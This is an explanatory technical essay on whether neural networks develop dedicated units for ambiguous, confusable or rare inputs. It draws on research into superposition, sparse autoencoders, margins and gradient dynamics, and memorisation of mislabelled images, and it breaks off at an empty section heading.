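# Do neural networks keep special units for ambiguous and confusable inputs?

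## What counts as a unit, an ambiguous input and a rarely active feature

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of one layer affects the next. A trained network handles most inputs easily and a few with difficulty. Some inputs have two readings, some closely resemble inputs that call for a different answer, and some get almost equal scores for two answers. Researchers have asked whether training produces special components for such cases that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, or whether the same components handle both easy and hard inputs, but no published result settles the question.

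The question "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" is ambiguous because it does not name the sport. The most valuable player that year was LeBron James in basketball and Alex Bregman in baseball. The question comes from AmbigQA, a collection of questions in which human annotators found several plausible readings. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with a clarified version that specifies the NBA, the American basketball league, and compares what happens inside a language model, a network trained to continue text, when it processes each version. The paper reports that a handful of internal measurements, sometimes only one, can be used to distinguish vague questions from clear ones. Whether such a measurement is a special component for ambiguity depends on how "component" and "ambiguity" are defined.

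### Five ways for an input to be hard

An ambiguous input has more than one reasonable reading or label, even for a well-informed person. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, use a stricter test for questions, which count as ambiguous when their valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test because Tbilisi is right for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. The distinction matters because many experimenters treat variation in a model's sampled answers as a sign of ambiguity. A model's answers can also vary because it lacks the relevant fact and invents them, and a model that has learned about only one Georgia may give the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in AmbigNQ,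 the dataset behind AmbigQA, that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that fail the stricter test. For example, the answers to a question about where the oldest bristlecone pine stands name a peak, a state and a country, all for the same tree. A component that tracks the older labels could therefore be tracking variety in the answers rather than ambiguity.

An ambiguous input need not be difficult in other ways. The Georgia question has a familiar form, and a model can assign Tbilisi a much higher probability than Atlanta if the question mostly referred to the country in its training text.

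A confusable input has one right answer but closely resembles inputs that have a different answer. For example, "What is the capital of Austria?" differs by two letters from the same question about Australia. A careful reader finds only one meaning in it, and a competent language model clearly distinguishes Vienna from Canberra.

Closeness to a decision boundary is a separate property, because it depends on the network as well as the input. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define a classifier's decision boundary as the set of inputs on which two or more classes tie for the highest score. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class, and it is close to zero for inputs near the boundary. Lei and colleagues also trained the same architecture repeatedly from different random starting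 points and found that the resulting networks disagreed about some images, though less often with longer training and with more training data. A clear photograph of a cat can therefore be near the boundary of one network and far from the boundary of another that differs only in its random starting point.

A kind of input is rare in training if it made up a small share of the examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model for which Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The model trained on 100 billion tokens, so even this small share comes to about 130 million. Arabic script is rare in that training text, but it has its own characters and hardly anything else looks like it.

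An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, whereas a rare input has a few examples there. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, describes a network trained to recognise everyday objects that may label a radiology image of a liver "airplane" with 100% confidence. The scan is not ambiguous to a radiologist, does not resemble an airplane and, given the network's certainty, lies far from any decision boundary.

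In practice the properties often travel together, which is why people run them together. Yousefzadeh studied a 20-layer network that sorts small images into ten classes, looking at its last hidden layer, where 64 numbers represent each image. Most test images lay far from the decision boundaries there. Ambiguous images lay close to a boundary, and so did adversarial ones, images that someone has altered slightly in order to mislead the network. The ambiguous images also lay far from the region that the training images span. An experimenter who collects near-boundary images from such a network will pick up ambiguous, unfamiliar and tampered ones in the same net. (Yousefzadeh uses "margin" for the distance to the boundary. In the last layer, where scores are weighted sums, the distance to the line where two classes tie equals the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference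 between their weight vectors, so the two measures usually rank images alike.)

### Neurons, channels, coordinates and features

A unit is one measurable component of a network, and studies differ in which kind they measure. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A channel in an image network is one filter that the network applies at every position, so its activation is a map of values. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a hidden state called the residual stream. This is a long list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, and a coordinate is one entry in the list.

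Researchers use the word "neuron" in different senses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve it for places where the architecture singles out individual numbers, for instance by applying a ReLU to each. If the architecture doesn't single them out, one could multiply the whole list of numbers by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and get a network with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. Transformers apply no ReLU to the residual stream, so there is less reason to treat its coordinates as natural parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of this kind. They average the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the question and examine single entries of the average.

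A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or Arabic script. Networks usually represent a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across units whose strength shows how strongly the feature is present. Sometimes the pattern involves only one neuron, but often it involves several, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

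A leading explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was active only occasionally, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. Interference causes less error as features become rarer, because two features that are each active 5% of the time, independently, coincide on only 0.25% of inputs, and the ReLU removes much of the remaining noise.

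A rare feature is easy to store in shared space, but it also has less influence on how the network divides that space. When Elhage and colleagues made the feature at one corner of the pentagon rarer than the rest, its neighbours moved towards it, and once it was rare enough the network stopped representing it. A feature got its own dimension only under some combinations of importance and rarity. Interference also adds connections to the weights that serve no purpose and exist only because directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the whole model.

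### Finding a unit and testing it

If features lie across many neurons, inspecting neurons one at a time will miss them. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for the directions instead; Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adopted it for the same reason as Bricken and colleagues. Its input is a list x of activations from the network under study. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(E(x − c) + e), where E is a matrix of weights and c and e are constants that training sets. A decoder then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Df + c. Each entry of f, together with its column of D, is a latent: the column gives a direction and the entry gives its activation. Training reduces

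‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

the squared error of the copy plus a sparsity penalty on the total activation. The penalty makes it cheap to describe each x with a few latents and costly to use many, and λ sets the exchange rate. Every column of D has length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty with tiny activations and long directions. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion lists of activations, and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Whether latents are parts of the network or products of the method remains in dispute.

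The activation frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues found that the latents in one of their larger autoencoders clustered around two frequencies, roughly one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. A human reader could make sense of almost all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the rarer group, which appeared to be an artefact of training the autoencoder. Extreme rarity alone is therefore poor evidence that a latent has a special function. A coordinate of the residual stream is almost never exactly zero, so its activation frequency is meaningful only relative to a chosen threshold.

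A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Zhang and colleagues use the standard form, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, in this case that a question is ambiguous. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the rest of the network may or may not use it.

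To find that out, researchers can use ablation, in which they switch a unit or feature off, or fix it at its average, and record what changes. To ablate a latent, Bricken and colleagues run the model up to the relevant layer, subtract the latent's direction multiplied by its current activation, let the model finish, and compare the token probabilities with those from the unmodified run. In steering, researchers instead add to the activations, replacing the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is the size of the push. Ablation tests whether the network relies on something it normally computes, while steering tests whether pushing along a direction can change behaviour, which may happen even if that direction plays little part in normal operation.

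An intervention can also affect calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Removing a unit could make a network overconfident without changing any of its top answers, and an experiment that counted only correct answers would show no effect.

### A toy example of a dedicated unit

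A dedicated unit is a unit or feature that is active mainly on hard cases of some kind and whose removal mainly harms performance on those cases. Simple arithmetic is enough to build one. Suppose a classifier measures evidence *a* for class A and evidence *b* for class B, each between 0 and 1, and answers A whenever the score *a* − *b* is above zero. Suppose also that inputs with strong evidence for both classes belong to B. For example, class A could be "bird", with wings as evidence, and class B could be "mammal", with fur as evidence. A bat has both wings and fur, and is a mammal.

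A picture of a bat with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8 scores +0.1, and the classifier wrongly answers "bird". Now add a unit

*h* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1.5)

and let it enter the score with weight −1.5. For the bat, *h* is 0.2, which contributes −0.3 and brings the score to −0.2, so the answer becomes "mammal". For a robin with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 the evidence adds up to only 1.0, the unit stays silent, and the score remains +0.8.

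The bat alone does not prove that the classifier needed the unit, because giving fur slightly more weight would also have fixed the error. The score *a* − 1.2*b* is −0.06 for the bat and still makes the robin clearly a bird. A unit like *h* is needed when certain other inputs must also be classified correctly. Suppose a faint image with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15 belongs to B, like the bat, but an image halfway between the two, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.475, belongs to A. Any weighted sum gives the halfway image the average of the other two scores. If both are negative, the average is too, so no choice of weights can get all three right. With *h*, the scores are −0.05 for the faint image, −0.2 for the bat and +0.025 for the halfway image, which are all correct. A special unit is needed only where adding up ordinary evidence gives the wrong answer, and an input can lie very close to a boundary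 without needing one.

In the toy, the unit *h* can also be active without changing the answer. If *a* and *b* vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, *h* is active on 12.5% of inputs but changes the answer on only 3.75%. On most of the others, the plain score already gives B, and on the rest, *h* adds too little to change the answer from A to B. An experimenter who ablated *h* and looked only at the final answers would see no effect on 70% of the inputs that activate it.

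Superposition can make such a unit impossible. Elhage and colleagues describe a network that stores two features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions, but it then cannot represent both being present at once. Applied to the toy, that scheme keeps only the difference *a* − *b*. The next layer then receives 0.1 for the bat, the same value it would receive for a picture with a very faint wing and no fur, so no later unit can respond differently to the two.

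Bricken and colleagues found something like the toy case in a real model. It had hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics. If the model represented the word and the subject separately, it could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A joint feature lets it predict more sharply the noun phrases that physicists write. Bricken and colleagues think this explanation is probably right to some extent, though they allow that the sparsity penalty may favour joint latents whether or not the model uses them. The pressure towards a joint feature arises when adding separate boosts predicts poorly, which can happen even on easy, unambiguous inputs such as "the" in a physics text.

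### Three views and a claim in three parts

There are three views of how networks handle hard cases. The first is that they learn many units like *h*, each for a particular rare or confusing kind of input. The second is that a few general units respond to uncertainty from any source and make the network's output less confident. The third is that the combined weight of ordinary features, like *a* and *b* in the toy, settles close cases without any special unit.

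The claim that a network has a dedicated unit for hard cases has three parts: the unit is selective for those cases, it is rarely active, and it causes the network's behaviour on them. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. If the outgoing weight of *h* is set to zero, *h* remains as selective and as rarely active as before, and a probe would still find it, but removing it has no effect on the network's behaviour. If most of the classifier's inputs are bats, *h* is still selective and influential, but it is active most of the time.

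Tests by Bricken and colleagues on a latent for Arabic script show how difficult it is to measure a latent's selectivity and causal effect. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, over 600 times its share of the training text. The figure was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so the choice of threshold could make the latent look unselective or almost perfectly selective. The latent also missed some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", and another latent was active on exactly those tokens. Ablating the first latent lowered the probabilities that the model gave to Arabic characters, but ablating only one may understate what the two do together. The first latent does well on selectivity, rarity and causal effect, but it is not a unit for ambiguous or confusable inputs, because Arabic script is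 uncommon in the training text but unambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues' probes provide evidence about how selective certain coordinates of the hidden state are, and their steering provides evidence about how those coordinates influence behaviour. Neither experiment shows whether anything in the model is rarely active, because a coordinate of the hidden state has some value on every question, clear or vague.

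## Why training puts pressure on cases near the boundary

All three views rely on the fact that, during training, an example the network classifies with low confidence changes the weights far more than one it already classifies correctly with high confidence. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (these responses make up the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

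A classifier with two classes usually trains on the logistic loss. The network gives an input the score s, and the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the label y is 1 rather than 0. The loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. As s rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). With label 1 the loss therefore changes at the rate −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1, and with label 0 at the rate p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. One expression covers both:

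gradient with respect to the score = p − y,

the predicted probability minus the label. In terms of the margin m, its size is 1/(1 + exp(m)). An example with a margin of 6 contributes about 0.0025, and one with a margin of 0 contributes 0.5, or 200 times as much.

Suppose that 1% of the examples sit exactly on the boundary and the other 99% have a margin of 6. The boundary examples contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the average and the rest contribute 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025, so 1% of the examples supply about two thirds of the total gradient size. This is a feature of late training. At the start all scores are close to zero, every example contributes about 0.5, and the same 1% supply only 1%. (Examples on the wrong side of the boundary contribute more still, up to 1 each, which gives mislabelled examples a large share too.)

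Individual training examples can produce large gradients that cancel and leave the network's prediction unchanged. If 70% of annotators label an ambiguous image 1 and 30% label it 0, its average gradient is p − 0.7, where p is the predicted probability of label 1. This average is zero once the network predicts 70%. Each labeled copy of the image still contributes a gradient of size 0.3 or 0.7, averaging 0.42, for as long as training lasts, but copies with different labels push the score in opposite directions, so it stays where it is. A confusable image has one right label, so all its copies push the score in the same direction until the margin is large.

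Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of cancellation in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, using language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Early in training, the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly. Around that point, the share of changes in individual tokens' losses that cancelled out rose from about 50% to 95%, which alone reduced overall progress tenfold. The changes also became smaller, but this reduced progress only 1.5-fold. The measurements pool all tokens, so they can't separate cancellation caused by ambiguous text from cancellation caused by unrelated tokens competing for the same weights.

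### The closest examples fix the boundary

If a classifier already gets every training example right, the easy examples eventually stop affecting the decision boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The theorem assumes that some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that the training steps are small enough. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, whatever the starting point.

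Examples near the boundary dominate training because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. When the weights have grown to g times their unit length, an example whose margin at unit length was γ contributes roughly exp(−gγ). At g = 10, an example with γ = 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with γ = 2, and the ratio increases as the weights keep growing. In the limit, only the closest examples, the support vectors, move the weights, and the final direction is a weighted sum of them alone. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with 16 points in a plane, four of which are support vectors. Deleting the other 12 and retraining would produce the same boundary.

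The gap to the best margin shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps takes about a million. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, so late training can improve its decisions while damaging its calibration.

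The original theorem covers a deep network only if a single layer is training and no ReLU still switches on or off for any training example. The second condition assumes that the set of units active on each example no longer changes, which is what is in dispute here. Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, removed this assumption for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training these networks leads to weights that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though the margin need not be the largest possible.

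Under those conditions, the final weights are a weighted sum of gradients from examples on the margin. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for images whose gradients would add up to the weights of a trained classifier, and recovered recognisable training images from networks trained on 500 pictures. The examples nearest the boundary evidently leave a trace in the weights. But *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that other sets of points can satisfy the same conditions, so the trace does not identify those examples uniquely.

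Current language models fall outside the theory in several ways. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to networks with residual connections, but normalisation layers and the standard form of attention, both of which transformers use, still violate its assumptions. The boundary also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight, ended at a different boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier proofs, some showing that Adam maximises the ordinary margin and others that it maximises a margin that measures the weights by their largest entry. Language models also cannot separate their training data, because many texts allow several next words. Mircea and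 colleagues report that the open model OLMo-7B reached a loss of 2.03, equivalent to a typical probability of 13% for the token that came next.

Even where the theorem holds, the closest examples may not be a small group. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) explains that with enough input dimensions, every training example becomes a support vector with high probability. For n examples drawn from a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, about n log n dimensions are enough. The theorem is also about which examples fix the boundary, not which units carry out the classification.

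### When a rare feature is worth its space

Whether a network can afford a separate feature for a hard case depends on what else needs the space. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues rebuilds its compressed list of features x as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight on the squared error for feature i.

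The smallest case has two features and one dimension, and Elhage and colleagues compare three arrangements for it: keep only one feature, keep only the other, or store the two in opposite directions. They give both features the same activation frequency. A feature that is rarely needed but decisive requires different frequencies, and the same comparison is easy to work out. Let the common feature have frequency c and importance 1, and let the rare feature have frequency r and importance I. A dropped feature is replaced by its average, which costs its variance times its importance. Opposite directions cause an error only when both features are active, and each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The expected losses are:

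| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the rare feature | I(r/3 − r²/4) |
| Drop the common feature | c/3 − c²/4 |
| Store both in opposite directions | cr(1 + I)/6 |

Suppose the common feature is active on half of all inputs and the rare one on 1%. The best choice is to drop the rare feature if its importance is below about 0.34, give it the whole dimension if its importance is above 124, and have the two features share the dimension if its importance is in between. If the rare feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, the lower threshold hardly changes but the upper one rises to about 1,250. A rare, decisive feature is therefore well worth storing, but usually in a shared dimension.

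The lower threshold barely depends on rarity because two features stored in opposite directions interfere only when the rare one is active. In more crowded arrangements, such as the pentagon of five features, a common feature causes an error in its neighbour's output even when the neighbour is inactive. That error remains however rare the neighbour becomes, while the benefit of storing the neighbour shrinks.

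Other toy models show the same general pattern. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), space is best allocated when a little more of it would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares space. For features that are active on 1% of inputs, always with equal strength, the paper's formulas make sharing the best choice over about a fifty-fold range of importance. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained the network of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features. When the features differed in frequency, a wider network represented more of them, starting with the most frequent, and the more frequent features also took up more space.

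Language models show signs of the same trade-off. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines autoencoder latents that respond to a single token in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Of these latents, 66.5% belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of latents with mixed responses. Rarer tokens mostly appeared in the mixed latents. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty could contribute to this pattern, but it can't explain a result by Merullo and colleagues, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises. They found that two language models represented a factual relation as a direction only if its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough in training.

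Importance is fixed in the toy network, but in a classifier the gradient from a hard case shrinks once any change to the network gets that case right. If an adjustment to ordinary features corrects the case first, little pressure remains to build anything else.

### New units or adjusted old ones

The bat from the earlier toy classifier shows why training relies more on ordinary features than on a special unit at first. If we multiply the classifier's scores by ten, so that the robin counts as easy, the score becomes 10*a* − 10*b* + *vh*, where *a* and *b* are again the evidence from wings and fur, and the special unit *h* still has an outgoing weight *v* of zero. The robin scores 8 and contributes a gradient of only 0.0003. The bat scores 1, so the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 73%, and the gradient is 0.73. Each weight's gradient is this number times the activation that the weight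 multiplies, which is 0.9 for wings, 0.8 for fur and 0.2 for *h*. One step of gradient descent lowers the bat's score, and less than 3% of the drop comes from *h*, while the rest comes from reweighting wings and fur.

The special unit can catch up if the ordinary weights stop making progress. No weighted sum of wings and fur correctly classifies the bat and both the faint and halfway images from the same example, so the three images' gradients on the two ordinary weights eventually cancel. But *h* is inactive on the faint and halfway images, so only the bat affects *v*, and it pushes *v* in the same direction until the bat is classified correctly.

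Even a deadlock doesn't require a rarely active unit. The score

1.3*a* − *b* − 0.4 max(0, *a* + *b* − 0.6)

also classifies all four images correctly: −0.02 for the faint one, +0.025 for the halfway one, −0.07 for the bat and +0.91 for the robin. With *a* and *b* spread evenly as before, its non-linear unit is active on 82% of inputs, against 12.5% for *h*. The hard cases call for a bend in the boundary, and a unit that is active on most easy inputs can supply it.

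*Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a network made this sort of adjustment while learning to separate two overlapping clouds of points. The network first came to rely on a few strong features, such as a point's location, and later reduced their influence in the regions where the decision was close. The loss sometimes rose before it fell again. The method tracks how the output depends on the inputs, so it shows that training revised an early rule but not which internal units changed.

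There is good evidence about which examples language models learn late. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a short interval and levelled off again. The drop came at a similar time in runs with different random starting points. The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages early, and those in reasoning and code late. It was also later to learn rare tokens and tokens that it could predict only from a long stretch of preceding text.

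Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller model with extra weight on samples that contained many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training, and its validation loss fell 11% faster. This fits the idea that examples on the verge of being learned drive much of the progress. But tokens learned late are not necessarily ambiguous or confusable, and loss curves alone can't show whether a sudden drop comes from a new unit or a new combination of old ones.

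The loss may be a poor guide to when a feature formed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports probe results from transformers trained on tasks such as addition and graph search, where some features formed while the loss was almost flat. Many of these features disappeared after the loss dropped. A late improvement may therefore depend on features that appeared much earlier, and a feature present halfway through training may be missing from the finished network.

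The three views differ over where the pressure from hard cases goes. One view holds that networks learn many units for particular cases. On this view, deadlocks are common because natural data contain a long tail of rare cases that conflict with the general rule, and the pressure builds up on the units that are active on those cases and few others.

The view that a few general units signal uncertainty fits ambiguous inputs best. If an input's labels are evenly split, a score of 4 gives an average loss of about 2.02, while a score of 0 gives only 0.69. A unit that shrinks scores whenever the evidence conflicts would therefore reduce the loss on every ambiguous input, whatever its subject. It would help little with the bat, because there the network has to change its answer rather than become less confident in it.

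If ordinary features jointly decide close cases, training spreads its updates over many existing weights. These updates may also move similar inputs near the boundary further apart in the network's internal space. Once the margins there are large enough, the gradients fade and no longer drive a special unit to form.

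## First view: rare and confusing cases get units of their own

The best case for this view starts with training examples whose labels can't be predicted from the rest of the data. A network must either store the label of such an example or get it wrong, and networks store many of these labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that image classifiers commonly reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training images even when they reach only 50% to 80% on new ones. They can also reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with all its labels assigned at random.

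### Why a good classifier has to memorise

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, angle and setting. A few subgroups are common but most are rare, so many will appear exactly once in a training set. Suppose the set contains one photograph of a kiwi, which has hair-like feathers and no visible wings. If the other bird photographs don't help the classifier recognise it, the classifier has to memorise that this picture shows a bird, or it will probably fail on later kiwis too.

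One photograph of a kiwi doesn't show how common kiwis are. If they make up 1 in 50,000 photographs, storing the label will probably help classify later ones, and if they make up 1 in 50 million, it almost certainly won't. The classifier can't distinguish these cases, so its best policy is to store every such example, including unusual ones that will never come up again.

The cost of not doing so depends on how common a subgroup is likely to be, given that it has appeared once. Let α be a subgroup's share of all the data and n the number of training examples. The probability that the subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging α with those probabilities as weights gives the expected share of a subgroup that has appeared once:

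τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman proves that each time a classifier gets wrong a training example that is the only one from its subgroup, this adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the lowest error any method could achieve. He illustrates this with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose shares follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half the size of the first, the third is a third the size, and so on). About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the added error would be about 7 points, on top of a lowest achievable error of about 15%. If no subgroup has a share near 1/n, where n is the number of examples, not memorising adds almost nothing to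 the error.

Some wrong labels are also worth storing. If a subgroup has only one training example and its label is wrong, the classifier can't detect the error, and that label is still the best guess. In a well-populated subgroup, the error can be detected from similar examples, so storing the wrong label doesn't help and can do harm. The argument also assumes that storing one example's label affects how the network labels other members of the subgroup, which Feldman calls coupling. If the network stores something that identifies only one photograph of a kiwi, that won't help it classify later photographs of kiwis.

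Feldman's definition of memorisation compares training with and without the example. For an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

P(a network trained on all the data answers yᵢ) − P(a network trained on everything except example i answers yᵢ),

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. If networks label an image correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.8.

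Directly measuring how much networks memorize each training image would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They scored each image by the difference in accuracy on it between networks trained with it and networks trained without it. On ImageNet, 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images from training lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

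Feldman and Zhang's strongest evidence comes from pairs of images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. Of the 888 test images involved, 774 depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall test accuracy. In most pairs, the two images look alike to a human. The pairs with the strongest influence are nearly always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, so part of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites further support from language tasks.

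The images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so memorisation covers many hard cases. But the theory concerns a classifier's answers and doesn't specify which units produce them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training example and copies the label of the closest one, memorises perfectly but has no units.

Feldman and Zhang found evidence that memorisation happens mostly before the last layer. They trained a network on the whole of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and then retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had evidently already moved each memorised image close to others with the same label, so retraining the last layer required little memorisation.

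### Five channels for a mislabelled image

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on where networks keep such labels, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: CIFAR-10 (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). They changed 10% of the training labels in each set to a random wrong class. A network that gives one of these images its wrong label must have memorised that label, since the rest of the data points to a different one.

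They first measured how much the two kinds of image contributed to the gradient in each layer. The mislabelled 10% contributed about as much as the other 90%. The two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 (−1 means exactly opposite) in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. This kind of conflict could push a network to build special units.

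Maini and colleagues found that no single layer stood out as storing the memorised labels. They reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retrained it on clean images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer was retrained without those images. The other layers therefore held enough information to reproduce the memorised answers.

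Maini and colleagues then searched for single channels in a nine-layer convolutional network. For a given image, they used gradients to find the channel whose removal would most increase the loss on that image while preserving performance on a random batch of others. They switched that channel off and repeated the search until the network's prediction changed. To keep the search from exploiting tiny weaknesses, they averaged the network's predictions over five noisy copies of the image. Changing the prediction took 5.1 removals on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones, and over 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The removals for mislabelled images also did less damage to performance on the rest of the training set. The channels were scattered across the network, in much the same layers for both kinds of image.

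These numbers are weaker evidence for dedicated units than they look, because the search didn't compare images with equal margins. Suppose that every removal reduces the margin by 0.4. The network then changes its answer after five removals for an image with a margin of 2 and after fifteen for one with a margin of 6, even though neither image has units of its own. Mislabelled images plausibly have smaller margins, since they sit among correctly labelled images of another class. Switching off five channels rather than sixteen would also affect other images less in any network, and the search deliberately picked channels that mattered little to other images. The counts also don't show whether the channels are rarely active, because a channel can matter to one image and still respond to thousands.

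For naturally atypical images, Maini and colleagues repeated only the tests on whole layers. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, ran the channel search on a real minority, blond men in the celebrity portraits of CelebA. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men make up 1% of the training images, so a network can do well by associating blond hair with women. Changing the network's answer took considerably fewer channel removals for blond men than for other people. In about three quarters of cases, removing those channels improved accuracy on new images for the group with the lowest accuracy, which is the opposite of what coupling predicts. The network had apparently stored individual blond men in a way that didn't help it with other blond men.

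### Giving memories a place of their own

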